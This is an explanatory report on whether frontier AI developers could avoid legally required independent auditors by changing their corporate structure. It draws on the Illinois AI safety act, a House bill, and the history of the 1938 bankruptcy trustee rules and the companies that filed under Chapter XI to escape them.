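# Whether frontier AI developers can avoid required independent overseers by choosing a different legal structure

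## What an independent overseer is and how a company might avoid one

An independent overseer is a person or body outside management's control that examines a company and reports on it or constrains it. Company auditors are the most familiar example, and bankruptcy courts use more powerful overseers. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require the largest AI developers to retain an independent auditor, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that is not yet law, would add a more powerful overseer for the very largest developers. Could a developer avoid such a duty by changing its legal structure, or by offering a voluntary arrangement instead?

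Whether a developer can avoid a required overseer by changing its legal structure depends mainly on what the law attaches the duty to and who chooses the structure. If the duty comes with a legal form or procedure that the company chooses, the company can usually choose another. After 1938, for example, Chapter X of American bankruptcy law required an independent trustee for large companies, and many of them filed under a neighboring chapter that did not. A duty based on revenue, spending or computing power, counted across a whole corporate group, is much harder to avoid. The Illinois act and the House bill both work that way, so changing corporate form alone would probably not free a developer from either.

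### Frontier developers and the case for outside oversight

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The House bill uses the same number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the word "frontier" to systems no more than a year behind the best in existence, so its threshold moves with the technology. A fixed number is easier for a court to apply, but developers can also see exactly where the duty begins.

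That paper gives two reasons for outside oversight. First, much of the information that bears on safety, such as security arrangements and the details of how a company tests its models, is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so publication alone cannot show whether the safeguards work. Second, outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself, because self-assessment has gone badly in other industries. Someone independent therefore has to see the private material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. Several of the contributors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, so their enthusiasm calls for some caution, but the two reasons hold regardless.

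Developers have voluntarily promised little oversight of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Internal auditors and risk executives are employees, so they are not independent overseers as defined above, but most of the companies had not committed in writing even to these roles. The study graded only documents, and companies may do more than they write down.

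### Who appoints it, who pays it, and what it may see

Because any company can call a contractor independent, an overseer's independence has to be judged by who appoints it, who pays it, what it is allowed to see, and what it can do.

Both AI texts let the developer choose its overseer. The U.S. House of Representatives bill limits that choice to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the Commerce Department would license to assess the largest developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects IVOs to compete for developers' business on speed, competence and price, and expects the threat of losing their licenses to keep them rigorous. But a developer may also prefer a lenient assessor, so Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. Which effect would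 be stronger seems to depend on whether the licensing office can distinguish a fast assessor from a lenient one, and nobody has yet run such a system for AI.

Payment creates a similar problem. The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer pay its auditor but forbids it to tie the fee to the result, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The House bill has no rule on who pays an IVO but calls for regulations on conflicts of interest and on disclosure of IVOs' funding. An evaluator can also depend on developers while receiving little money from them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its subsidized use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR otherwise takes no payment from the companies.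 In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) raises a different conflict, that of an assessor reviewing controls it helped design. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the conflict is real, and financial auditors have long had rules against it.

A legal right makes the most visible difference in access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and cut back the scope of its work. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An evaluator in that position can complain or walk away. An auditor under the Illinois act has a statutory right to access all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although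 the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

### The scale of powers

The last of the four questions is what an overseer can do. The weakest overseer reports privately to management, which may ignore the report. A stronger one reports to a regulator or court that has its own powers. An overseer that can block a decision is stronger still, and the strongest replaces management altogether. The table lists six overseers in roughly this order.

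| Overseer | Who picks it | Who pays it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator under a private contract | The developer | Varies | Report to management, and publish if the contract allows |
| Auditor under the Illinois act | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Write a report that the developer must publish and send to the state, with redactions |
| IVO under the House bill | The developer, from among licensed bodies | No rule in the bill | Report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |
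| Bankruptcy examiner | A court, or a Justice Department office with the court's approval | The bankrupt company's estate | Investigate and report, without running the company |
| Independent director | The company's owners or board | The company | Vote, and block a decision where the company's rules give a veto |
| Disinterested trustee in bankruptcy | A court, or a Justice Department office with the court's approval | The bankrupt company's estate | Take over or supervise the company's affairs |

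The Illinois auditor is only a slightly stronger overseer than the private evaluator, because its findings reach the state only through the developer. An IVO would report directly to the regulator, and if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, only the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model. None of the AI laws and bills discussed here provides for a trustee.

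Independent directors are hard to place on the scale. Some hold a veto that no examiner has, yet they owe their seats to the owners or the board, who can often decline to reappoint them. A trustee, by contrast, answers to a court. An overseer's power does not therefore guarantee its independence, and a company that wants less oversight may reduce either one. Substitution means replacing a required overseer with a weaker one, or with an equally strong one that the company selects.

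### Vehicles, triggers, avoidance and evasion

A legal vehicle is the legal form or procedure a company acts through, such as a type of corporation, a group structure, or a chapter of bankruptcy law. A trigger is the set of facts that makes a company subject to a duty. Under the 1938 bankruptcy law, the two were nearly the same, because a large company faced a mandatory trustee only if its case went forward under Chapter X. The Illinois General Assembly separated the two by basing its trigger on both computing power and revenue, and by defining a "person" to include corporations, partnerships, trusts, limited liability companies, and groups of persons acting in concert.

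Tax law is the best-known setting for the distinction between avoidance, which is lawfully arranging matters so that a duty does not apply, and evasion, which is breaking a duty that does apply. If a town requires sprinklers in every restaurant with more than 50 seats, an owner who installs 48 seats avoids the rule, while one who installs 80 and tells the inspector there are 48 evades it. A harder case is an owner who opens two 40-seat dining rooms side by side, under two company names, with one kitchen. On a literal reading neither company needs sprinklers, though a fire would threaten 80 diners. The town could close that gap by counting all seats under common control, or by adopting an anti-avoidance rule, which would extend the sprinkler requirement to any arrangement an owner makes in order to escape it.

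Penalties apply only to evasion. Illinois can seek up to $1 million from a large developer the first time it fails to have its audit done, but nothing from a company below the threshold. Avoidance doesn't always defeat the law's purpose. The owner with 48 seats really does run a smaller restaurant, and a developer that stays under 10^26 operations may have reduced the risk that worried legislators, though less so as training methods improve and the same computing power produces a more capable model. Avoidance is troubling when the structure changes on paper and the activity continues as before.

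### Four ways out

A company can avoid an overseer by choosing a different legal structure at the start if the law offers two options for much the same purpose and requires an overseer in only one, as bankruptcy law did. Founders of an AI company can choose, for instance, between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That choice can determine who sits on the board, but it doesn't change a duty that applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model.

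An existing company can try to avoid a required overseer by restructuring. It might put model training in one company and sales in another, so that neither meets all the conditions that trigger the requirement, or transfer a model to a new owner. Rules that add up the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, are meant to prevent companies from avoiding the requirement by splitting. Restructuring is a greater threat to overseers that a company has created in its own governing documents, such as a foundation or trust with the right to appoint directors, than to those required by law, because the former keep their powers only as long as the company's structure provides for them.

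Moving to another jurisdiction is the most expensive way to avoid an overseer if the law applies wherever the product is offered. The Illinois General Assembly's registration rule covers large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part. A developer that moved its head office to Texas would still have to register as long as it served customers in Illinois.

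A company can also leave its structure alone and offer a voluntary substitute. In September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord carries no legal weight and is meant to sidestep new government rules. Such a substitute works before any legal duty exists, by making legislation look unnecessary. Once a duty applies, hiring a friendlier auditor than the law allows is evasion, unless the law accepts an alternative. The Illinois act accepts a federal alternative if the state has designated it. A developer may comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

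### Why bankruptcy is a useful comparison, and where it fails

Legislatures seldom let the same companies choose between a procedure with an independent overseer and a similar one without. American bankruptcy law did so from 1938 to 1978, and the long record of how managers and their lawyers used that choice is evidence of how companies behave when they can easily avoid a required overseer. The record has little bearing on whether AI audits find real dangers.

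The comparison is limited because a company that files for bankruptcy is asking a court for protection from its creditors and a chance to cut its debts, and the law can make an overseer a condition of that relief. An AI developer has made no such request, so a legislature has to define what triggers oversight and identify the companies that meet the definition. Governments could set similar conditions where developers do want something from the state. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, which would make the audit a condition of winning the contract, though a developer could still decline to bid.

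Bankruptcy also gives rights to the people with money at stake. Creditors know who they are, and they can object before the judge to the debtor's choice of chapter or ask for a trustee. The people whom a dangerous model might harm mostly have no relationship with the company, no claim to file, and usually no hearing to attend when it reorganizes. Illinois gives them no right to sue under its act. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty for a missed audit, though the state's emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its registration statement or to correct false information in it.

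Bankruptcy trustees and AI overseers also differ in timing. A trustee arrives after a company has failed, sorts out its affairs and leaves. The AI rules call for repeated examination of companies that may be healthy and growing fast. A developer can therefore reconsider its structure every year, whereas a bankrupt company mostly made its choice once, when it filed.

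## The mandatory bankruptcy trustee of 1938 and the companies that filed elsewhere

Before 1933, no federal statute allowed a failing American company to reorganize, that is, to cut or reschedule its debts and stay in business. Lawyers improvised by combining two older court procedures. A federal judge appointed a receiver to run the company while its creditors and shareholders negotiated, and a foreclosure sale then moved the assets into a new corporation on the terms they had agreed. *A New Deal for Corporate Bankruptcy* (Lubben 2025) describes this "equity receivership" as a loose process that insiders could bend to their own needs. The article is partly advocacy, since Lubben, a law professor, wants Congress to bring back something like the trustee of 1938, but its account of the receiverships agrees with what judges and critics wrote at the time.

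### How insiders ran receiverships

A receiver was nominally an independent overseer because a court made the appointment, but the company's own president or general counsel could get the job. The receivership of the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul Railway, whose collapse in 1925 was the biggest business failure of the decade, became notorious after Max Lowenthal published a book about it in 1933. According to Lowenthal, whose account Lubben follows, the railroad's bankers and the bankers' law firm effectively chose the judge, the creditor who brought the case, and the makeup of the committees that bargained on investors' behalf. Many committee members came from institutions that owned none of the securities they claimed to represent. A banker and a lawyer from the two firms had written the reorganization plan at a resort hotel before the receivership began, with almost no input from the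 railroad.

In 1934 Congress passed section 77B of the Bankruptcy Act, which covered corporations other than railroads. A plan bound a whole class of creditors if holders of two-thirds of the debt in that class accepted it and the judge found it fair. This dealt with creditors who held out for full payment, but it did little about insiders, because management could stay in charge and any trustee the judge appointed could be a friend of one of the parties. Levi (1938), in *Corporate Reorganization and a Ministry of Justice*, pointed to two further faults. The judge ruled on fairness only after a majority had accepted the plan, which favored the majority. And the investment bank that had sold the bonds could often keep the list of bondholders private, so scattered investors had trouble finding one another.

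The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress had created in 1934 to protect investors, studied these reorganizations at length and pressed for a new law. In June 1938, Congress replaced section 77B with Chapter X of the Chandler Act.

### What Chapter X required

In any Chapter X case where the company owed $250,000 or more, the judge had to appoint a "disinterested" trustee. Below that sum, the judge could leave management in possession. Section 158 listed who did not count as disinterested, and Levi gives the list in full. It excluded the company's creditors and stockholders, and anyone who had underwritten its outstanding securities or, in the previous five years, any of its securities. It also excluded anyone who within two years had been a director, officer, employee or attorney of the company or of such an underwriter. A final clause excluded people with any other interest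 materially adverse to a class of creditors or stockholders. The trustee's lawyer had to be disinterested too. Few of the people who ran the Milwaukee receivership could have qualified.

At the judge's direction, the trustee first investigated the company's conduct, property and finances, and reported any fraud or mismanagement, along with any lawsuits the company could bring over it. Creditors, stockholders and the SEC also received a report. The trustee then invited proposals and either drew up a reorganization plan or explained to the judge why none would work. If the company owed more than $3 million, the judge had to hold a hearing and then send any plan worth considering to the SEC for an advisory opinion. In smaller cases, the judge could decide after the hearing whether to ask for the SEC's opinion.

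A plan went to a vote only after the judge had approved it, and the voters received the SEC's report with it. Holders of two-thirds of the debt in each class had to accept the plan. Unless the company was insolvent, holders of a majority of each class of stock also had to accept it. The judge then had to confirm that the plan was "fair and equitable."

Those three words referred to the absolute priority rule, which required each class of claimants to receive full value before the class below it received anything. Suppose a reorganized company is worth $6 million and owes $4 million to secured lenders and $5 million to unsecured bondholders. The lenders get $4 million, the bondholders share the remaining $2 million, and the shareholders get nothing. Managers who own much of the stock, as they did in several of the cases below, therefore lose their investment as well as their control.

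Opponents of the compulsory trustee said that an outsider would not understand the business. Levi replied that the trustee could hire the company's officers, and that the judge could appoint one of them as a second trustee to run operations. Opponents also feared vindictive trustees who would see fraud everywhere, but Levi thought that past trustees had, if anything, been too lax. In response to the objection about cost, Levi admitted that in some cases the trustee's work would not be worth the expense to that company's creditors. He suggested paying for it from a general fund, because independent trustees would raise standards in all reorganizations. The act contained no such fund, so each company's creditors paid the full cost of the trustee even though others also benefited.

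The first results encouraged the SEC. Clark (1939), in *The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Chandler Act*, reported that one trustee had discovered an unexplained cash withdrawal equal to a substantial part of the company's bond issue. Managers left in control were unlikely to have disclosed it. A few trustees had found grounds to sue over mismanagement or diverted funds. Others concluded early that no reorganization was feasible, and Clark noted that companies did not usually propose their own liquidation. This evidence is early and comes from an interested party, since Clark ran the SEC's reorganization division and was speaking less than four months after the act took effect.

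### Chapter XI and the choice of chapter

The Chandler Act also contained Chapter XI, a revision of an older procedure that let debtors settle with their unsecured creditors. Trade-credit groups with experience in small and middle-sized business failures sponsored the chapter. The U.S. Supreme Court later compared the two chapters section by section in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. American Trailer Rentals Co* (1965). The table lists the main differences, including one that Lubben adds about which judge heard the case.

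| Feature | Chapter X | Chapter XI |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the company | A disinterested trustee, if debts reached $250,000 | Usually the existing management |
| Who proposed the plan | The trustee | Only the debtor, meaning the bankrupt company |
| What the plan could change | Secured debt, unsecured debt and stock | Unsecured debt only |
| Independent study before the vote | The trustee's report, and the SEC's in large cases | None |
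| When the company could collect votes | Normally after the judge had approved the plan | Even before filing |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of the debt in each class, and a majority of each class of stock if solvent | A majority of unsecured creditors, by number and by amount |
| Standard for the plan | "Fair and equitable" | The same until 1952, then "the best interests of the creditors" |
| Judge | District judge | Bankruptcy judge |

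The company's lawyer chose the chapter when filing the petition. The drafters seem to have worried mainly that small firms would use Chapter X, the heavier procedure. A company filing under Chapter X had to show why Chapter XI would not give it adequate relief, but a company filing under Chapter XI did not have to make a similar showing about Chapter X. For a few months the drafters' worry looked justified. Clark described a clothing store with $7,500 of debt, a garage that owed less than $11,000 and a shoe store that owed about $33,000, all in Chapter X, and courts had already moved about ten cases to Chapter XI. Soon, however, the problem was larger companies filing under Chapter XI instead of Chapter X.

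Nearly everyone with influence over the filing had a reason to prefer Chapter XI. Managers stayed in charge, and the company's law firm kept the case, which it would have lost to the trustee's lawyer under Chapter X. According to a 1973 book on the bankruptcy business that Lubben quotes, any attorney "with so much as a passing interest in making money" would choose Chapter XI. Shareholders and secured creditors couldn't lose anything under Chapter XI without their consent. Even the bankruptcy judge may have had a stake, since a case that moved to Chapter X went to the district court. Lubben concludes that the SEC was the only significant party with any incentive to invoke Chapter X. The court cases contain a few exceptions, but scattered bondholders, who most needed a trustee, had little say in the choice.

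The SEC saw early that companies might use Chapter XI to escape a disinterested trustee. In January 1939 Clark argued that the law did not allow this. Chapter XI grew out of a procedure for people settling with their suppliers, while Congress wrote Chapter X to protect investors, who would lose that protection if companies with public securities could file elsewhere. Clark warned that if a company tried, its acts and any securities it issued in the process might be invalid. In 1961 the SEC still maintained that a company in need of a full reorganization could not use Chapter XI. But the 1938 statute had no express rule against this, so the courts had to supply one.

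### Case-by-case tests, 1940 to 1965

United States Realty, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange with about 7,000 stockholders, had guaranteed $3.7 million of mortgage certificates that its subsidiary had issued to some 900 investors. As Weintraub and Levin (1966) recount in *From United States Realty to American Trailer Rentals*, the company wanted to postpone repayment of the certificates and cut their interest without changing its own stock. It planned to change its guarantee through a Chapter XI case and the subsidiary's debt through a case in New York state court.

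The SEC asked for a rule that large corporations with many stockholders belonged in Chapter X, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to adopt one in *SEC v. United States Realty & Improvement Co.* (1940). The justices held that the company fell within the literal terms of Chapter XI, but that a judge should withhold relief under that chapter if Chapter X was available, adequate and closer to the policy of the act. The test was which chapter would better serve "the public and private interests concerned including those of the debtor." Here, many scattered investors would lose while the stockholders gave up nothing, so the company had to leave Chapter XI.

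One part of the ruling helped companies that wanted to avoid a trustee. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy court had jurisdiction over such a company even if Chapter XI was the wrong chapter for it, so nobody could later attack the court's orders in a separate lawsuit. This greatly weakened Clark's warning about invalid securities, because a company was fairly safe if nobody objected during the case.

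Congress had been considering a much simpler test. A 1940 House bill would have closed Chapter XI to any corporation with a class of securities held by 100 or more creditors or stockholders. The subcommittee called the change desirable but removed it from the bill after the *United States Realty* decision, because immediate action no longer seemed necessary. The SEC's report on the bill supported that conclusion. It's impossible to know whether the full Congress would have passed the provision, but Transvision, General Stores, Crumpton Builders, American Trailer Rentals and W.T. Grant, whose cases follow, all had well over 100 public investors, so there would have been little to litigate about whether they could use Chapter XI.

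In 1952, Congress added section 328, which let the SEC or any party in interest ask the judge to dismiss a Chapter XI case that "should have been brought" under Chapter X, unless someone filed a proper Chapter X petition. Congress did not specify which cases those were. It also dropped the "fair and equitable" requirement from Chapter XI. The Senate report gave a sensible reason: the owner of a small business could not settle with suppliers at a discount if the law wiped out the owner's stock. But the change also covered any public company that managed to stay in Chapter XI. Shareholders could now keep such a company while bondholders took a loss, which gave them more reason to avoid the trustee.

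The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Stores Corp. v. Shlensky* (1956) concerned a company with more than 7,000 shareholders but no publicly held debt. The justices again rejected the SEC's request for a fixed rule for public companies. They said the choice between Chapter X and Chapter XI depended on "the needs to be served", not on size or capital structure. Those needs could include protecting public creditors, investigating misconduct, replacing managers, or restructuring debts too complicated for a simple settlement. The justices left in place the lower courts' decision that Chapter X was appropriate. A shareholder with 3,000 shares had joined the SEC's motion, so the agency did not always act alone. Justice Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the 1940 ruling should apply only to its own facts, especially after Congress had removed the fairness requirement from Chapter XI.

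A test based on needs gave lawyers something to argue in almost every case. In the cases Weintraub and Levin collected, Transvision had stayed in Chapter XI in 1954, although 425 public investors owned about a third of its stock. Wilcox-Gay stayed in 1956. Liberty Baking had to leave in 1957, partly because its plan changed the claims of public bondholders. Weintraub and Levin thought it unsound to distinguish public creditors from private ones, because Chapter XI covered all unsecured creditors.

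The Fifth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Crumpton Builders, Inc.* (1964) shows most clearly what investors stood to lose. Crumpton built inexpensive "shell homes" and sold securities to the public shortly before its market collapsed. It offered its unsecured creditors, including 630 bondholders, 15 cents on the dollar. The stockholders would keep the whole company, and the president and his wife owned 39% of the stock. The stockholders' book equity would have risen from slightly below zero to about $1.7 million. Crumpton argued that 15 cents was generous because the bonds had recently traded at about 6 or 7 cents. The judges answered that investors had set that price without any real information about what a rescued company would be worth. The bank that acted for the bondholders joined the SEC in asking for Chapter X, and the appeals court agreed with them. But the court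 too declined to set a rule and instead listed factors to weigh, including fairness, the honesty of management, business prospects, cost, and the risk of cutting off the company's credit.

Soon afterwards Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, criticized the whole approach in *SEC v. Canandaigua Enterprises*. In passages that Weintraub and Levin quote, Friendly wrote that the needs test gave predictable results at the extremes but was "a highly erratic guide in the broad middle range." He thought that the competing needs were largely impossible to weigh and that, without studies of how the two chapters worked, each judge would fall back on personal experience. He considered a ceiling on debt in Chapter XI cases but thought that only Congress could set one. The court instead presumed that a plan changing publicly held debt belonged in Chapter X,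 and that a plan changing only the claims of suppliers and others who had dealt privately with the company belonged in Chapter XI.

The justices took much the same approach the next year in *American Trailer Rentals*, a case that should have been easy. The company had raised $3.6 million by selling trailers to hundreds of small investors in the western states and leasing them back, paying the investors 2% of the price each month. It never made a profit. Over three years it took in $395,610 in rentals and paid the trailer owners $613,021, partly with money meant for new trailers. Its executive vice president estimated that one or more members of management had misappropriated at least $141,000. Under the Chapter XI plan, investors would swap their trailers for stock in a new company that the officers and directors would effectively control. Two banks would be repaid in full on loans that officers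 and directors had guaranteed. The district judge disapproved of those terms but let the case stay in Chapter XI, and the appeals court called the case borderline.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, saying the two chapters were "not alternate routes, the choice of which is in the hands of the debtor." As a general rule, a company that wanted to adjust publicly held debt had to use Chapter X. The exceptions were narrow, such as a plan that affected a few investors who knew the business, or one that only gave the company a short extension to pay. Even without public debt, a company with many stockholders might belong in Chapter X if there was evidence of misconduct or a need for new managers. But for the third time, the justices declined to adopt an absolute rule, partly because Congress had not drawn one. They cited the subcommittee's 1940 decision not to advance such a rule, which the subcommittee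 had made because it thought the Court had already dealt with the problem.

Even the general rule left room for argument. In *Burton*, a district judge reconsidered in light of the new decision but still kept the company in Chapter XI, reasoning that making public investors give up interest was only a minor adjustment. In 1977 the Second Circuit allowed another company with publicly held debt to stay in Chapter XI, partly because it might not have survived Chapter X. In 1978, forty years after the two chapters were created, the First Circuit tried to simplify matters with a two-step test (*In re Continental Investment Corporation*). A judge should first ask whether the plan was a major reorganization of public debt. Such a plan had to go to Chapter X, and the judge should weigh other needs only for other plans.

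### W.T. Grant and the number of Chapter X cases

In 1975 W.T. Grant, a retail chain with more than $1 billion of debt and thousands of small shareholders, filed under Chapter XI. Lubben calls this the practice taken to its "logical if ridiculous extreme." Judge Friendly had written in *Canandaigua* in 1964 that no one would doubt that a giant corporation in serious trouble, with publicly held debt and stock, needed Chapter X. In 1965 the Supreme Court had said that debtors and their lawyers were not free to choose between the two chapters.

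Some companies still used Chapter X. Lubben counts an average of just over 105 cases a year after 1950, with a median of 101, and an average of 127 a year from 1965 through 1975, with a median of 115. Chapter X cases made up about a tenth of business bankruptcy cases in the postwar period. Lubben thinks small numbers were probably inevitable because Chapter X was for companies with public investors. The higher average after 1965 is consistent with *American Trailer Rentals* having pushed some companies back into Chapter X, but it may only mean that more companies failed in those years. Lubben does not estimate how many companies belonged in Chapter X but filed under Chapter XI, so the counts can't establish what share of them avoided the trustee.

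### Self-interest or a bad procedure?

Lubben argues that managers and lawyers avoided Chapter X to protect their jobs and fees. A rival explanation is that Chapter X was slow and expensive enough to destroy companies that Chapter XI could have saved. Friendly gave the best-known version in *Canandaigua*, where he wrote that a judge had to weigh a nearly certain Chapter XI settlement, perhaps an unfair one, against the chance of a better plan from a Chapter X case "during which the patient may die before an operating room is ready." His court nevertheless sent that company to Chapter X.

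Some companies did fail after courts forced them out of Chapter XI. Herold Radio told the court that it lacked the cash flow to keep operating under a trustee, but the judge transferred the case to Chapter X and bankruptcy followed. Liberty Mortgage was forced out of Chapter XI, and the court then dismissed its Chapter X case. Both companies may have been past saving under any chapter. Weintraub and Levin also cite Dilbert's, a supermarket company whose stockholders lost everything in Chapter X. That isn't evidence of a bad procedure, because Dilbert's was insolvent and its unsecured creditors received the new stock, which is how absolute priority should work. In *American Trailer Rentals*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress had not designed either chapter to prolong the life of every terminally ill company, and that the thoroughness of Chapter X often saved money in the end.

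The complaint about delay has more support. The SEC had too few staff to review plans quickly, and it hesitated to hire more because bankruptcies come in waves. Companies' attempts to get into Chapter XI made this worse. According to Lubben, a dissenting judge observed in 1963 that the SEC was spending much of its time fighting them. Some also complained that district judges gave trusteeships to poorly qualified people as patronage. Any party could object to an unqualified trustee, but a lawyer might hesitate to offend the judge over a marginal case. Lubben thinks both problems are largely solvable.

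Creditors' preferences offer one way to compare the explanations. Creditors should have welcomed the trustee if insiders avoided Chapter X only for their own benefit, and opposed Chapter X if it destroyed value. In *Crumpton* the bondholders' bank asked for Chapter X, but in *Continental Investment* nearly all the creditors who took a position opposed it. Continental owed about $42 million to some 1,600 public investors. Roughly 90% of its bondholders and all its senior banks had approved the Chapter XI plan. Large institutions had negotiated the terms at arm's length, and the bankruptcy judge had found no wrongdoing by management. The SEC objected alone and won, though the First Circuit remarked that Congress's assumptions about public investors might be outmoded.

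The approval figure needs some caution, because the bondholders voted without a trustee's report, and the district judge had found a need for an independent investigation of pending lawsuits against the company. Still, the 90% of bondholders who approved cannot all have been insiders protecting their fees. Self-interest probably explains why managers and their lawyers so regularly chose Chapter XI, whatever the merits. Even so, the trustee may not have been worth the cost in every case, and Levi had conceded in 1938 that it would not be. It is unknown how often the cost exceeded the benefit. Friendly complained in 1964 that nobody had studied how the chapters worked, and Lubben's counts do not measure what creditors recovered.

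### The repeal of 1978

In the 1978 Bankruptcy Code, Congress ended the argument over which chapter a company could use by putting companies of every size into a single Chapter 11. It modeled the new chapter on the old Chapter XI but extended it to secured debt and stock. Management would normally stay in control of the company, and the SEC lost its formal role, though it could still appear and comment. The Senate had proposed a trustee for publicly traded companies, but the House wanted the same rules for everyone, and they compromised on an examiner for some large cases.

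Supporters of repeal often argued that nobody wanted to use Chapter X. Lubben replies that "nobody" meant the insiders, and cites the legal scholar Eric Posner's history of the 1978 act for the view that most bankruptcy professionals outside the SEC had a selfish interest in getting rid of the chapter. He also quotes two practitioners who opposed repeal, arguing in 1973 that Congress could improve both chapters without destroying a system that had served the parties well for thirty-five years. Low use was a weak argument for abolishing the trustee requirement in any case, since the companies that avoided the trustee had helped to keep the numbers down.

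The duty to appoint a trustee remained law for forty years, and the Supreme Court read it broadly. It failed in practice because the managers whom a trustee would displace chose which chapter to file under, and they risked little by choosing the wrong one. Section 328 provided for dismissal or transfer, with no fine. If the SEC objected and won, the company usually had to start the Chapter X case it should have filed originally, and its managers stayed in control in the meantime. Continental Investment filed in April 1976, the SEC objected that June, and the appeal ended in October 1978.

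Stricter oversight alone could not fix this, because every safeguard Congress put in Chapter X but not in Chapter XI gave managers another reason to file under Chapter XI. The 1940 bill would instead have tied the duty to the number of a company's investors, which managers could not change by filing a different petition.

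## Optional trustees, mandatory examiners and directors chosen by the debtor since 1978

Under the 1978 Code, a company normally enters Chapter 11 as a debtor in possession, which means its managers stay in charge. It gets an independent overseer only if someone asks a judge for one. The judge can appoint a trustee for a good enough reason, and must appoint an examiner in larger cases if a party requests one. Owners have also supplied overseers themselves by adding "independent" directors to the board shortly before the company files.

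### Trustees for cause

Under section 1104(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, a judge orders the appointment of a trustee for cause, which includes fraud, dishonesty, incompetence and gross mismanagement by current managers. A judge can also order one if it would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate, which is the property used to pay creditors. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that supervises bankruptcy cases, then selects the person.

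Under the 1938 law, whether a company got a trustee depended on the size of its debts. Now anyone who wants a trustee has to prove cause, usually against managers who control the company's records. The word "current" also helps the company, because before filing for bankruptcy its board can replace a chief executive whose conduct would have been the cause.

Judges rarely appoint trustees in Chapter 11, as Lubben notes. Robert Miller, a law professor, suggests in *What History Tells Us About the Value of Bankruptcy Directors* that creditors prefer other remedies. Large cases normally have an official committee of unsecured creditors, which can investigate the company at the estate's expense. If the company unjustifiably refuses to bring a plausible lawsuit, for instance against its owner, the committee can ask the judge for permission to bring it on the estate's behalf, known as derivative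 standing. Creditors who obtain it control the lawsuit, which a trustee would otherwise take over. The rarity of trustees is therefore weaker evidence than the Chapter XI filings were that managers avoid trustees.

### Examiners and the FTX ruling

Section 1104(c) applies when there is no trustee and a party or the U.S. Trustee asks for an examiner. The court "shall order" an appointment if it would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate, or if the company has more than $5 million of fixed, liquidated, unsecured debt, not counting what it owes to insiders or for goods, services and taxes. Roughly, debt is "fixed" if it does not depend on a future event and "liquidated" if its amount is known, so most of what counts is bonds and loans without collateral. The $5 million threshold has not changed since Congress set it in 1978, and inflation has brought many more companies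 above it.

Some bankruptcy judges in Delaware and New York nevertheless treated the examiner as optional even above $5 million, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). They relied on the statute's instruction that an examiner conduct "such an investigation of the debtor as is appropriate." They reasoned that if a creditors' committee was already investigating, the estate would pay twice for the same work.

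The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX tested that reading. FTX had been valued at $32 billion earlier in 2022, and it collapsed over eight days that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, appointed John Ray, an experienced bankruptcy practitioner, as chief executive, and Ray put the group into Chapter 11. Within weeks, the U.S. Trustee asked for an examiner. FTX and its creditors' committee objected that an examiner would cost creditors money and repeat work already under way. The bankruptcy judge refused the request, partly because he considered Ray "completely independent" of the founders.

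The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, reversed that decision in *FTX Trading, Ltd. v. Vara* (2024). Judge Restrepo's opinion rests mainly on the wording of the statute. He read "shall" as a command that the phrase "as is appropriate" doesn't soften, because a qualifying phrase normally applies to the words just before it, and here those words concern the investigation, not the appointment. Congress also could have written "if appropriate" but wrote "as is appropriate" instead. A judge therefore decides what kind of investigation suits the case, but not whether to have one.

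Restrepo then compared the two situations in which the statute calls for an examiner. In the first, a judge weighs everyone's interests, while in the second the judge only checks whether the debt exceeds $5 million. If judges could weigh interests in both, the $5 million rule would add nothing. The Sixth Circuit had also concluded in 1990 that an examiner is mandatory above that amount. The legislative history supported this reading, since the Senate floor manager in 1978 had described the examiner as automatic in large cases of great public interest.

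The Third Circuit also rejected the complaint about duplication. An examiner must be disinterested, and the law bars a debtor in possession from carrying out an examiner's investigation of itself. This mattered at FTX, where parties had repeatedly questioned whether the company's bankruptcy lawyers had a conflict of interest because they had advised it before the collapse. An examiner must also file a public report, which neither Ray nor the creditors' committee had to do.

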